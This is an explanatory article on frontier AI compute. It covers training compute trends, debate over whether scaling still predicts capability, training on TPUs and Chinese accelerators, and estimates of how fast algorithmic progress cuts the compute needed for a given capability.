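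OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, it did not do so because reinforcement learning takes a lot of experimentation, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and because OpenAI was short of time, chips and suitable training tasks. Anthropic was also ahead in coding. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied at least 200,000 of them.

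This explanation implies that the savings were temporary. Scaling up post-training took little extra compute at first because it started so small. According to one estimate that Epoch AI cites, post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would reach the same level in eight months. After that, tripling post-training would take about as much compute as tripling everything. Epoch AI therefore predicted that growth in training compute would resume and that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5.

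GPT-6 has since been released, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as one of the two models at the top of the ECI. But OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train either OpenAI model, so the prediction remains unconfirmed. OpenAI had the hardware for a large training run. In March 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was training what he hoped would be the world's best model at its new site in Abilene, Texas. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, estimates that the site's planned 400,000 to 500,000 chips could pre-train a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4.5, though OpenAI may have used much less.

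GPT-5 scores 24 points higher on the ECI than the original GPT-4, with about three times the training compute. At 9 points for every tenfold increase, the extra compute accounts for about 4 points. The other 20 or so must have come from better methods and data, and from spending more compute on each answer. Mertens and colleagues found that compute explains most frontier progress, but their finding does not cover this change because they left out reasoning models. When they added ten of them as a check, frontier progress depended less on compute, although compute was still the largest factor.

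### Is scaling losing its predictive power?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that compute has become a poor guide to capability. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she questioned laws that single out models trained with more than a set number of FLOP, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. She extended the argument to performance in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025). Her main evidence is that small models now regularly beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. According to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026), she also argues in the 2025 essay that scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training loss, not how well a model will do at real tasks.

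Her examples are weaker than they look because they compare parameters rather than compute. Falcon 180B has more than 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but Meta trained Llama on over four times as many tokens, so Falcon took only about five times the compute. A fivefold reduction in seven months is still impressive. BLOOM was trained on only about two tokens per parameter, so the Chinchilla formula would predict a poor result for its size.

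More recent models are better evidence for Hooker's case. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 149 on the ECI and Grok 4 scores 147, although V4-Pro's pre-training took about a fiftieth of the compute estimated for Grok 4. V4-Pro came out nine months later, its compute figure leaves out post-training, and it may have benefited from training aimed at benchmarks or from other models' outputs. These factors could narrow the gap considerably, but they would have to be very large to close it.

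Small models' gains are also uneven. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) reports that a model's size explains over 80% of the variation in how many facts it has stored, but only about half of the variation in its command of language. A small model can therefore write as well as a much larger one but have stored far fewer facts.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether compute still predicts performance. They studied what the best models, rather than typical ones, achieve with a given amount of pre-training compute. Using thousands of open-weight models, they drew a curve of score against compute that 98% of models should fall below, then checked whether models released in the following months stayed below it.

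On four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the share of newer models under the curve was within two percentage points of the expected 98%. In mathematics, newer models kept beating the old limit, as Hooker would predict. Zhang and colleagues also found that models straight from pre-training often scored lower than others trained with less compute, while the best scores after post-training rose much more consistently with compute. Compute appears to predict what developers can achieve with a model better than it predicts how any particular model will score. But the test of successive periods covered only open-weight models up to March 2025, so it includes little of the shift to reasoning models.

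Hooker is right that a FLOP count is a poor way to rank models from different years or companies, but her examples do not show that extra compute has stopped helping. Llama 3 8B may beat Falcon 180B, but it scores six ECI points below Llama 3 70B. Similarly, GPT-5 beats GPT-5 mini, which beats GPT-5 nano. A developer who finds a more efficient method can use it to build a cheaper model or a better one, and the leading companies have generally wanted both.

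### Compute at the time of use

Reasoning models improve by working longer on each question, which seems to reduce the need for compute in training but increases the compute used for each answer. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, generating a million tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP, two thousand times as much as a direct answer of 500 tokens. A million tokens is realistic for a hard problem. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) records that Epoch AI's token budget for the main tiers of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, rose from 100,000 to a million during 2025.

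About 100 million answers of that length would take as much compute as V4-Pro's pre-training. A developer with few users could use much less compute overall by training a smaller model and having it generate more reasoning for each answer. With hundreds of millions of users, that extra reasoning could take a great deal of compute, and training more and generating less may take less in total. This is why developers train small models such as Llama 3 8B on so much text.

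Reinforcement learning adds some of the same computation to training, because the model has to generate every attempt and most attempts at a hard task may fail. Longer reasoning increases the compute needed for each attempt. The returns also diminish, as they do in pre-training. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, it published charts in which accuracy rose steadily with compute, both during reinforcement learning and when the model was used. The compute axes were logarithmic, so each further step up in accuracy required multiplying the compute again.

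Demand for chips has kept growing since reasoning models appeared. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* found that demand for tokens seemed to be rising much faster than the capacity to generate them. The type of hardware developers need has changed more than the amount. Agents generate many tokens as they work through long tasks, which makes memory bandwidth more important. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for this kind of work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' total 8-bit arithmetic speed grew 2.6-fold.

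## Can frontier models be trained on chips other than GPUs?

Google has trained frontier models on its own TPUs for years. The newsletter article *google challenges nvidia* quotes Google confirming that it trained Gemini 3, its leading model of late 2025, entirely on TPUs. Google was also running the finished model only on TPUs at the time. Gemini 3 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on various benchmarks, so it was a frontier model, and GPUs are not necessary to train one. Google also trained earlier versions of Gemini on TPUs, but few people noticed while those models seemed far weaker than OpenAI's.

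*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several pods of TPU v5p chips in more than one data centre. A pod is a set of directly linked TPUs. A v5p pod has 8,960 chips and the same peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic as about 4,200 H100s. Training made progress 93% of the time, and failures and recovery took up the rest. Google's Ironwood chip, from 2025, has a peak of 2,307 trillion FLOP per second, slightly more than Nvidia's B300. An Ironwood pod of 9,216 chips has the same peak speed as about 21,500 H100s.

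Anthropic (2026) says that it trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and matches each workload to the chips that suit it best. Later in April 2026, the company said that it was using over one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude, called Amazon its primary training provider, and committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's technology over ten years.

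This is weaker evidence than Google's. Anthropic did not say how many of the million chips it uses for training, or which chips trained which model, so GPUs may have contributed to every Claude model. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, which gives Anthropic a reason to choose Trainium apart from the chip's merits. But Anthropic's example shows that a leading developer can use three kinds of chip at once and is not tied to the one it started with.

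### How a TPU multiplies matrices

The grid of multiply-and-add units at the core of a TPU is a systolic array. Suppose a layer has to compute y = xW for a token that consists of just two numbers, x₁ and x₂, with a 2-by-2 matrix of weights. The TPU first loads the four weights from memory, one into each unit of a 2-by-2 grid, and they stay there. The calculation then takes three clock cycles:

1. x₁ enters the top-left unit, which computes x₁w₁₁ and passes the product down. It also passes x₁ itself to the right.
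2. x₂ enters the bottom-left unit, which computes x₂w₂₁ and adds the product from above. The sum, x₁w₁₁ + x₂w₂₁, is the first number of y. Meanwhile the top-right unit computes x₁w₁₂ and passes it down.
3. The bottom-right unit receives x₂ from its left, computes x₂w₂₂ and adds x₁w₁₂. This gives the second number of y.

The next token follows one cycle behind, so once the grid is full it finishes a token every cycle. A 256-by-256 array works the same way with 65,536 units. Each number that enters is used in 256 multiplications before it leaves, and only the edges of the grid exchange data with the rest of the chip. Most weight matrices are larger than the grid, so the TPU works through them in blocks and adds up the partial results. An 8,192-by-8,192 matrix is split into 1,024 blocks.

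The first token takes 511 cycles to pass through a 256-by-256 array, which is wasteful unless many more tokens follow. Many do in pre-training, where a batch contains millions of tokens.

A GPU divides the work more finely than a TPU. An H100 has 132 small processors, each with four matrix units that multiply much smaller blocks, such as 16 by 16, according to the online slides *Google TPUs Series*. The GPU keeps tens of thousands of groups of threads in progress at once, and when one group has to wait for data, another takes its place. A TPU has only one or two large cores, and the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, plans in advance when each block of data will move.

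GPUs are more flexible than TPUs. *TPU Deep Dive*, a technical blog post, explains that a systolic array moves data in a fixed pattern, which suits matrix multiplication perfectly but handles sparsity poorly.

This inflexibility has mattered less than sceptics expected. The transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) did not exist when Google was designing its first training TPU, but transformers now make up 74% of the work on Google's training TPUs. Jouppi and colleagues report that the block diagram of that 2017 chip still holds for Ironwood. They list six features of the 2017 chip that other training accelerators have since adopted, including matrix units, 16-bit or narrower arithmetic, stacked high-bandwidth memory and fast custom links between chips. They work at Google and so are not neutral judges of its influence, but modern GPUs do have these four features.

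Training and inference may again use different chips as developers generate more text with their models. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's eighth generation of TPUs has separate versions for training and inference.

### Training on Chinese chips

Google and Anthropic use chips that rival Nvidia's best. Chinese developers have had to use slower chips, so their training runs are a harder test of whether a developer can train models without Nvidia's hardware.

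In April 2025, Huawei gave early evidence that large models can be trained on chips other than GPUs. *Pangu Ultra* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 135 billion parameters, all active, trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 of Huawei's own Ascend chips. It reports better results than Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of the previous year. The run took an estimated 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming six operations per active parameter per token, which is a little over a quarter of what Meta used.

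But Pangu Ultra was not among China's best-known models. On 17 June 2026, Shen (2026) wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips. That changed on 30 June, when the delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports that Meituan used more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators and did not name their maker.

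Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, reports about 48 billion active parameters, more than 35 trillion tokens and "millions of accelerator-days" of pre-training. These figures are consistent. The rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token gives 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If "millions" means two million, the run would have lasted 40 days on 50,000 chips, with each chip performing about 58 trillion useful FLOP per second. That is about a seventh of the speed of an H100 at 40% utilisation, which is slow but plausible for a Chinese accelerator.

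In Meituan's own comparison, LongCat-2.0 was close to the leading Western models of spring 2026 in coding and further behind in science. It scored 59.5% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing and extending real software, compared with 58.6% for GPT-5.5 and 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. On GPQA Diamond, it scored 88.9%, several points below every Western model compared.

Huawei followed in July with openPangu-2.0-Pro, which has 505 billion parameters. Huawei did all the pre-training on its Ascend 910B chips, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code*. RCR Wireless had reported in January that the state-owned operator China Telecom trained its TeleChat3 models on the same chip (*China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware*, 2026). The table applies the rule to these runs and to a smaller Huawei model, *openPangu-R-72B-2512*.

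| Model | Developer | Active parameters | Tokens | Pre-training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | 135 billion | 13.2 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | 48 billion | 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| openPangu-2.0-Pro | Huawei | 18 billion | 34 trillion | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| openPangu-R-72B | Huawei | 15 billion | 24 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| TeleChat3-105B | China Telecom | 4.7 billion | 15 trillion | 4.2 × 10²³ |

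China Telecom released its newest model, Xing4.1-Preview, in November 2026. The model has 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, and was pre-trained on 8,192 of Huawei's newer Ascend 910C chips. The training run probably used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, because reaching that would have taken 98 trillion tokens, almost three times as many as LongCat-2.0 was trained on. 聯合新聞網's *陸國產替代加速度 中國電信推華為昇騰晶片訓練模型* reports that Xing4.1-Preview came third in coding and joint third in agent tasks in the November SuperCLUE rankings of Chinese models.

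Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) calls LongCat-2.0 the largest model yet to complete its training on Chinese chips. It is the largest by total parameters, but Pangu Ultra used about as much training compute fourteen months earlier. Both runs used about a fiftieth as much compute as Grok 4's. The chips are not necessarily the reason, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro used almost the same amount of pre-training compute as LongCat-2.0. Still, nobody has publicly demonstrated a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on Chinese hardware.

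### What leaving Nvidia costs

A developer who switches from Nvidia GPUs to other chips first has to replace software. Most code for training neural networks relies on CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. Over many years, engineers have written fast CUDA routines for almost every operation a model needs, and other chips need their own versions of these routines.

Some GPU code is easy to convert for other chips. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes a model for text and images trained entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. Its developers redirected the standard CUDA calls to Huawei's software with a single line at the start of their programs. But this did not work for the routine that sends tokens to different experts, which existed only as specialised GPU code, so they had to rebuild it from Ascend's own operations.

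New model designs can require more of this work. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes updating all 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in post-training on a Huawei cluster. The model's sparse attention, which relates each token to only some of the earlier ones, needed specialised routines because its computation is irregular. Running finished models presents similar problems. Huawei's chips use a separate version of vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) finds that this version supports only some of the features available on Nvidia's chips, and that support varies by release.

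Google has had to do this engineering work too, but has spread it over a decade. Its compiler, XLA, has supported every generation of training TPU, and engineers can reuse most of their earlier work because the TPU's basic design has changed little.

#### Speed

New software is often slow at first. Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) shows how much engineers can recover. The model has 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active, and the team reports results comparable to those of DeepSeek-R1. Its first setup achieved a utilisation of 18.9% on about 4,000 Ascend chips. The final one achieved 30.0% on about 6,000. Applying the team's reported gains to the starting figure gives the following steps:

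| Change | Utilisation afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 18.9% |
| Recompute only selected intermediate results, and move others to the host computer's memory | 21.9% |
| Exchange data for one part of the batch while computing another | 24.3% |
| Reduce the time accelerators wait for instructions from the CPUs | 28.2% |
| Merge small operations to save trips to memory | 30.0% |

The largest step, in the fourth row, had little to do with matrix multiplication. CPUs prepare the work for the accelerators, which are very expensive and sit idle whenever the CPUs fall behind.

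A utilisation of 30% is respectable. Reflection reached only 21% with Beam on Nvidia's B300s, so low utilisation also occurs on Nvidia chips. Ascend's bigger handicap is the chip's speed. With the final setup, Huawei's cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second, or about 240 per chip. DeepSeek-V3 has almost the same number of active parameters, and DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours imply about 1,540 tokens per second for each H800, more than six times the Ascend rate. The comparison is rough, since DeepSeek used faster 8-bit arithmetic for much of the work and the two models differ in other ways. At the measured rate, Huawei's 6,000 chips could have processed DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens in about four months, which is slow but feasible.

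#### Architecture

Developers can also change the model to suit the chip. China Telecom's *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) explains that the Ascend 910C is strong at matrix multiplication but has limited memory bandwidth and comparatively weak vector units, which handle other operations. Every layer adds some of these other operations, so the team compared a 60-layer design with a 45-layer one that activates more and larger experts in each layer. The shallower model did more of its computation as large matrix multiplications and trained about 10% faster.

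Huawei took this approach further with Pangu Ultra MoE. The team simulated about 10,000 possible models and chose the one with the highest predicted speed. The Ascend 910B's matrix unit multiplies 16-by-16 blocks, so the team preferred dimensions that are multiples of 256, which still divide evenly into these blocks after being split among several chips. The simulator predicted that one forward and backward pass on the full cluster would take 15.5 seconds, and the real pass took 17.2 seconds.

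It is hard to say how much these choices reduce a model's quality. China Telecom states that its shallower design preserves quality, but its comparison of the two designs gives only their speeds. A model redesigned for Ascend may also run less well on other chips. But developers who use Nvidia's GPUs also design for their hardware, and most published architectures come from them, so part of Ascend's disadvantage may come from running models designed for a different chip.

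#### Large clusters and failures

Small delays slow training more on thousands of chips than on hundreds, because all the chips have to wait for the slowest one before they can combine their results. China Telecom reserved some CPU cores for training and moved background tasks elsewhere, which raised training speed by 1–2% on 512 chips and by 5–10% on 8,192.

The team gained more by changing how it divided the model among chips. A common method, pipeline parallelism, gives each group of chips a few of the layers and passes the batch from group to group in portions. The later groups are idle at the start, and the earlier ones are idle at the end. With four groups and eight portions, each group is idle about 27% of the time. China Telecom instead stored a slice of every layer on each chip and reassembled each layer just before using it, which requires very fast links between chips. On a test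 cluster of 1,024 chips, this cut the time for one training step from 36.4 seconds to 31.8. Reorganising the calculations for Muon, a newer method of updating the weights, saved almost three seconds more.

Failures are the least documented drawback of training on other chips. Meituan reports that training LongCat-2.0 never went so wrong that it had to return to an earlier saved version of the model. That is encouraging for a run of this length, but it does not show how often chips broke down or how much time Meituan lost. RCR Wireless noted that China Telecom had not shared failure rates or training efficiency for TeleChat3.

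Google's experience suggests that reliability takes years of work on the hardware. Its pods use optical switches to route around broken machines. Without these switches, each host computer would have to be available more than 99.9% of the time to keep large jobs running well. Some defective chips keep running but produce wrong numbers, which can damage a model without anyone noticing. Google's Ironwood chip therefore has circuits that repeat a random sample of calculations during idle moments and compare the answers. These checks have found faulty chips that every other test missed.

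### Who makes the chips

A model trained without Nvidia chips may still depend on foreign technology. Open Source For You notes that earlier Ascend chips reportedly contained processor dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's leading chips and Google's TPUs, and high-bandwidth memory from Samsung in South Korea. It expects future Ascends to use dies from SMIC and memory from CXMT, both Chinese companies. The openPangu-2.0-Pro run therefore shows that Huawei's chips and software can train a large model, but not that China could have produced all the hardware by itself. LongCat-2.0 does not show this either, because the maker of its chips is still unknown.

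More Chinese developers are nevertheless moving to domestic chips. VietTimes' *Trung Quốc huấn luyện mô hình AI 285 tỷ tham số* reports that Alibaba is training its next models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head and expects to use Chinese chips for both pre-training and post-training of most of its later models. China Telecom is already training models with over a trillion parameters on Ascend. US export controls give these companies a strong reason to accept slower chips, so their choice is poor evidence that buyers in an open market would choose the chips for their price or performance.

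A developer can train a frontier model without Nvidia chips, and even without GPUs, but still needs enough accelerators to perform the same number of operations. Repeating Grok 4's training, an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take eight Ironwood pods (almost 74,000 TPUs) about 85 days at 40% utilisation. At the speed estimated above, Meituan's 50,000 chips would take about five and a half years.

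## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

Matching Grok 4 today would probably take less than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because training methods and data have improved since 2025. By most estimates, the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year. But the full range of estimates runs from about 1.6× to several hundred× a year, and researchers disagree about what causes the reduction.

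The usual measure is the compute-efficiency gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the training compute needed for the same capability. If an older method takes 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain score and a newer one takes 2 × 10²⁴, the gain is 5. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain, so a developer who uses 10²⁵ FLOP with the newer method has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The resulting model should be as good as one trained with the older method on five times the compute. A gain of 3× a year halves the compute needed about every seven and a half months, and a gain of 10× a year halves it about every three and a half.

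### Two ways to measure the trend

The simplest method is to pick a score and track the least compute needed to reach it. Mertens and colleagues did this for a score of 15% on MMLU-Pro (adjusted for guessing), which a model had reached by January 2023. By early 2025, the compute required had fallen 50-fold among major developers, or at least 6× a year, and about 8,000-fold when they included smaller developers, or at least 60× a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, tracks the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025 and estimates a fall of 16× to 60× a year.

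These trends usually depend on a handful of models, so a single release can change them greatly. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute, according to estimates at the time. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that at this pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. The measured rate also depends on the score chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found that the compute needed to recognise 60% of test images correctly halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months.

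The alternative is to fit a statistical model to many language models at once. The best-known example is Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers 231 models and uses a version of the Chinchilla formula:

loss = E + A/(q_N × N)^α + B/(q_D × D)^β

Here q_N and q_D measure how efficiently developers use parameters and data, and the formula assumes that both grow exponentially. Any improvement that growth in N and D can't explain is attributed to better methods. On this basis, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is about 2.8× a year, or 22,000× between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* quotes a similar range, 2–6× a year, from a 2024 study.

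The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is wrong. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft uses compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, while DeepSeek uses it only 2.3 times as efficiently. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains how such differences can bias the result. Developers decide how much data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If those with better methods choose to use less data, the fit will underestimate how much data helps and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time.

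Controlled experiments give an exponent β of about 0.37, while Epoch AI's fit gives about 0.04. Because the estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, Whitfill suggests, as a first pass, that Epoch AI's estimate is about nine times too high. Taken literally, this would lengthen the halving time from 8 months to six years. But the estimate could instead be too low if the companies with the best methods also have the most data. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 93% or 16.5%, depending on the direction of the correlation between methods and data.

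Mertens and colleagues avoid part of this problem by estimating each developer's efficiency separately. They attribute a 7.5× gain to progress that all developers shared between the study's first and last periods. That is roughly 3.5× a year, close to Epoch AI's original figure.

Ho and colleagues worked with benchmark scores instead of loss. By their estimate, the best models improved by the equivalent of about 13 ECI points a year. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 9 points, fivefold growth in compute a year accounts for about 6 of the 13. Better methods and data must then account for the other 7 or so, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by between 5 and 6. Their main approach gives about 6× a year. The result depends heavily on how many points a tenfold increase in compute adds. The same arithmetic gives 14× if it adds 7 points and 3× if it adds 11.

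| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | statistical model of loss | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Mertens and colleagues | statistical model of MMLU-Pro scores | 3.5× | |
| Ho and colleagues | statistical model of many benchmarks | 6× | 2–50× |
| Ho and colleagues | cheapest model at a given level | 10× | 2–400× |
| MIRI | cheapest model at a given level | 20× | 2–200× |

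The range for the 2024 estimate comes from a later calculation with newer data. MIRI's 20× figure is an overall guess rather than a direct result.

In Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026, Ho's best guess was that the compute needed for a given capability falls 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. This is higher than some published estimates partly because it includes post-training, which those estimates capture poorly because few developers disclose how much compute it takes. Ho calls the evidence shoddy and says the guess might change from one day to the next. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that uncertainty about this rate matters more than all other inputs combined when forecasting whether AI research could accelerate itself.

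### Reconstructing the progress

Ho doubts that new algorithms alone can explain such rates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have broadly similar designs and came out almost six years apart, yet a gain of 10× a year would make the later model about a million times as efficient.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reconstruct Epoch AI's total of 22,000× from individual changes. They started with ablation experiments on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, undoing one improvement at a time and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. No single change halved the compute needed. Moving the step that rescales the numbers inside each layer cut it by a factor of 1.87, a newer optimiser by 1.67, and newer schedules for the size of the weight updates by less than 1.05.

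Gundlach and colleagues also compared the transformer with its main predecessor, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a text one token at a time. The separate gains, including the one from replacing LSTMs, multiply to a predicted 21.7×, but making all the changes at once produced only 7.9×. They compare testing the changes separately to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might work far worse there than it did in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much of the car's improvement came from the engine.

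The size of this shortfall depends on whether one uses the fitted curves or individual training runs. For the changes made to transformers since 2017, multiplying the separate gains gives a predicted combined gain of 3.55×, compared with 1.33× from the fitted curves and 2.7× from individual training runs. The total is small either way. Gundlach and colleagues add published estimates for better data (3×), mixture-of-experts models (2×) and better ways of dividing text into tokens (1.6×), which brings the total at this scale to about 76×. Epoch AI's figure is 290 times larger.

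### Gains that grow with scale

Scale-dependent gains, which grow with the amount of training compute, could explain most of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million on the same collection of web text. They then fitted a curve to the lowest loss that each design reached with a given amount of compute, C:

- transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)
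- LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal gives the ratio of the compute an LSTM would need to the compute the transformer uses. This ratio is proportional to the transformer's compute to the power 0.39, so it grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Time on one H100 at 40% utilisation | Gain over an LSTM |
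|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 25 seconds | 15× |
| 10¹⁸ | 42 minutes | 90× |
| 10²⁰ | 3 days | 540× |
| 10²² | 290 days | 3,200× |

The LSTM runs stopped at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so all rows below the first are extrapolated. Early and modern transformers, by contrast, had almost the same exponent, which suggests that the smaller changes since 2017 help about equally at any scale.

Balancing model size and data better is another source of gains that grow with scale. Based on its 2020 scaling law, OpenAI advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models, but DeepMind's Chinchilla paper later showed that training text should grow as fast as model size. Following OpenAI's advice wasted little compute in small runs but much more in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that correcting it had cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3.7 by 2023. This figure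 is rough because it relies on DeepMind's uncorrected constants and assumes that developers had followed OpenAI's advice.

At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the compute frontier for 2023, the changes combine as follows:

352 (LSTM to early transformer) × 3.7 (more data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400.

The total before rounding is 3,360×. The transformer's share is much lower than in the table because it refers to an early transformer trained on too little text. Since gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them by their logarithms, so a gain of 100× counts twice as much as one of 10×. On this measure, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The total, equivalent to about 2.1× a year, differs from Epoch AI's estimate by a factor of 6.5.

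If this is right, much of the apparent progress required no new ideas. A developer who adopted the transformer in 2017 and only made it bigger would have seen the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grow every year. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, while their efficiency relative to ordinary transformers stays at 2×.

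It would also mean that small developers have gained far less than large ones. According to the table, the transformer brings only a sixth as much benefit at 10²⁰ FLOP as at 10²². At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress brings perhaps 20×, less than the 32× they expect from better hardware. But 10¹⁶ FLOP is only about 25 seconds of computing on one chip, and no company trains language models with so little. The gap between a real start-up and a large laboratory is therefore smaller, though it still widens as the laboratory's budget grows.

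Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that efficiency doubled about every 13 months for a developer who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and about every 7 months for one who kept up with the growth in compute. These estimates use totals from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, which were higher. Forethought suspects that the scale-dependent share is even larger than Gundlach and colleagues found, because two other papers put the gain from mixture-of-experts models at 7× and 20× in larger runs and found that it grows with compute.

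#### How far to trust the extrapolation

The experiments were tiny, with final runs that took three days on eight of Nvidia's older V100 GPUs and used texts only 128 tokens long. Extending the LSTM curve by five orders of magnitude greatly magnifies any error in its slope. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curve fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Without that fixed point, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress in every case, so this finding is more reliable than the total.

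The LSTMs may also have done badly for lack of tuning, since researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. The study did not compare training datasets, and it leaves out post-training and everything after 2023. Its total is within a factor of 6.5 of Epoch AI's estimate, but this is only weak support because that estimate may itself be badly biased.

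Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, make a similar distinction between compute-dependent advances, which pay off mainly in large runs, and compute-independent ones, which help at any scale. From published results, they estimate gains of 20–50× for the transformer and 7–11× for mixture-of-experts models, both compute-dependent. The compute-independent changes they studied were worth 1.7× at most. They also tested several changes on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters:

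| Change | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (compute-dependent) | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention (compute-dependent) | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Three compute-independent changes together | 3.5× | 1.8× |

The compute-dependent changes made the smaller model much less efficient and the larger one only slightly less efficient. This fits the theory, but neither change was useful at either size. The compute-independent gain roughly halved when the model doubled in size, so it may also depend on scale, shrinking as models grow. Two sizes so close together can't show what happens in runs a million times larger.

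Sanderson and colleagues conclude that models would keep improving even if nobody could get more compute. Gundlach and colleagues expect progress to slow substantially in that case. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of scale dependence with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T. If T stops growing, capability eventually gets stuck at T², however clever the researchers are. The real world is probably less extreme, because the smaller changes to transformers do seem to help at a fixed level of compute, though not by much.

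### How much is due to better data?

Better data may explain much of what these experiments leave out, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Early developers trained models on barely filtered web pages, while developers now filter the text carefully, pay experts to write more and generate some of it with other models. As an example of how much compute this can save, Ho cites DistilBERT, a small model trained using Google's BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took about 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT.

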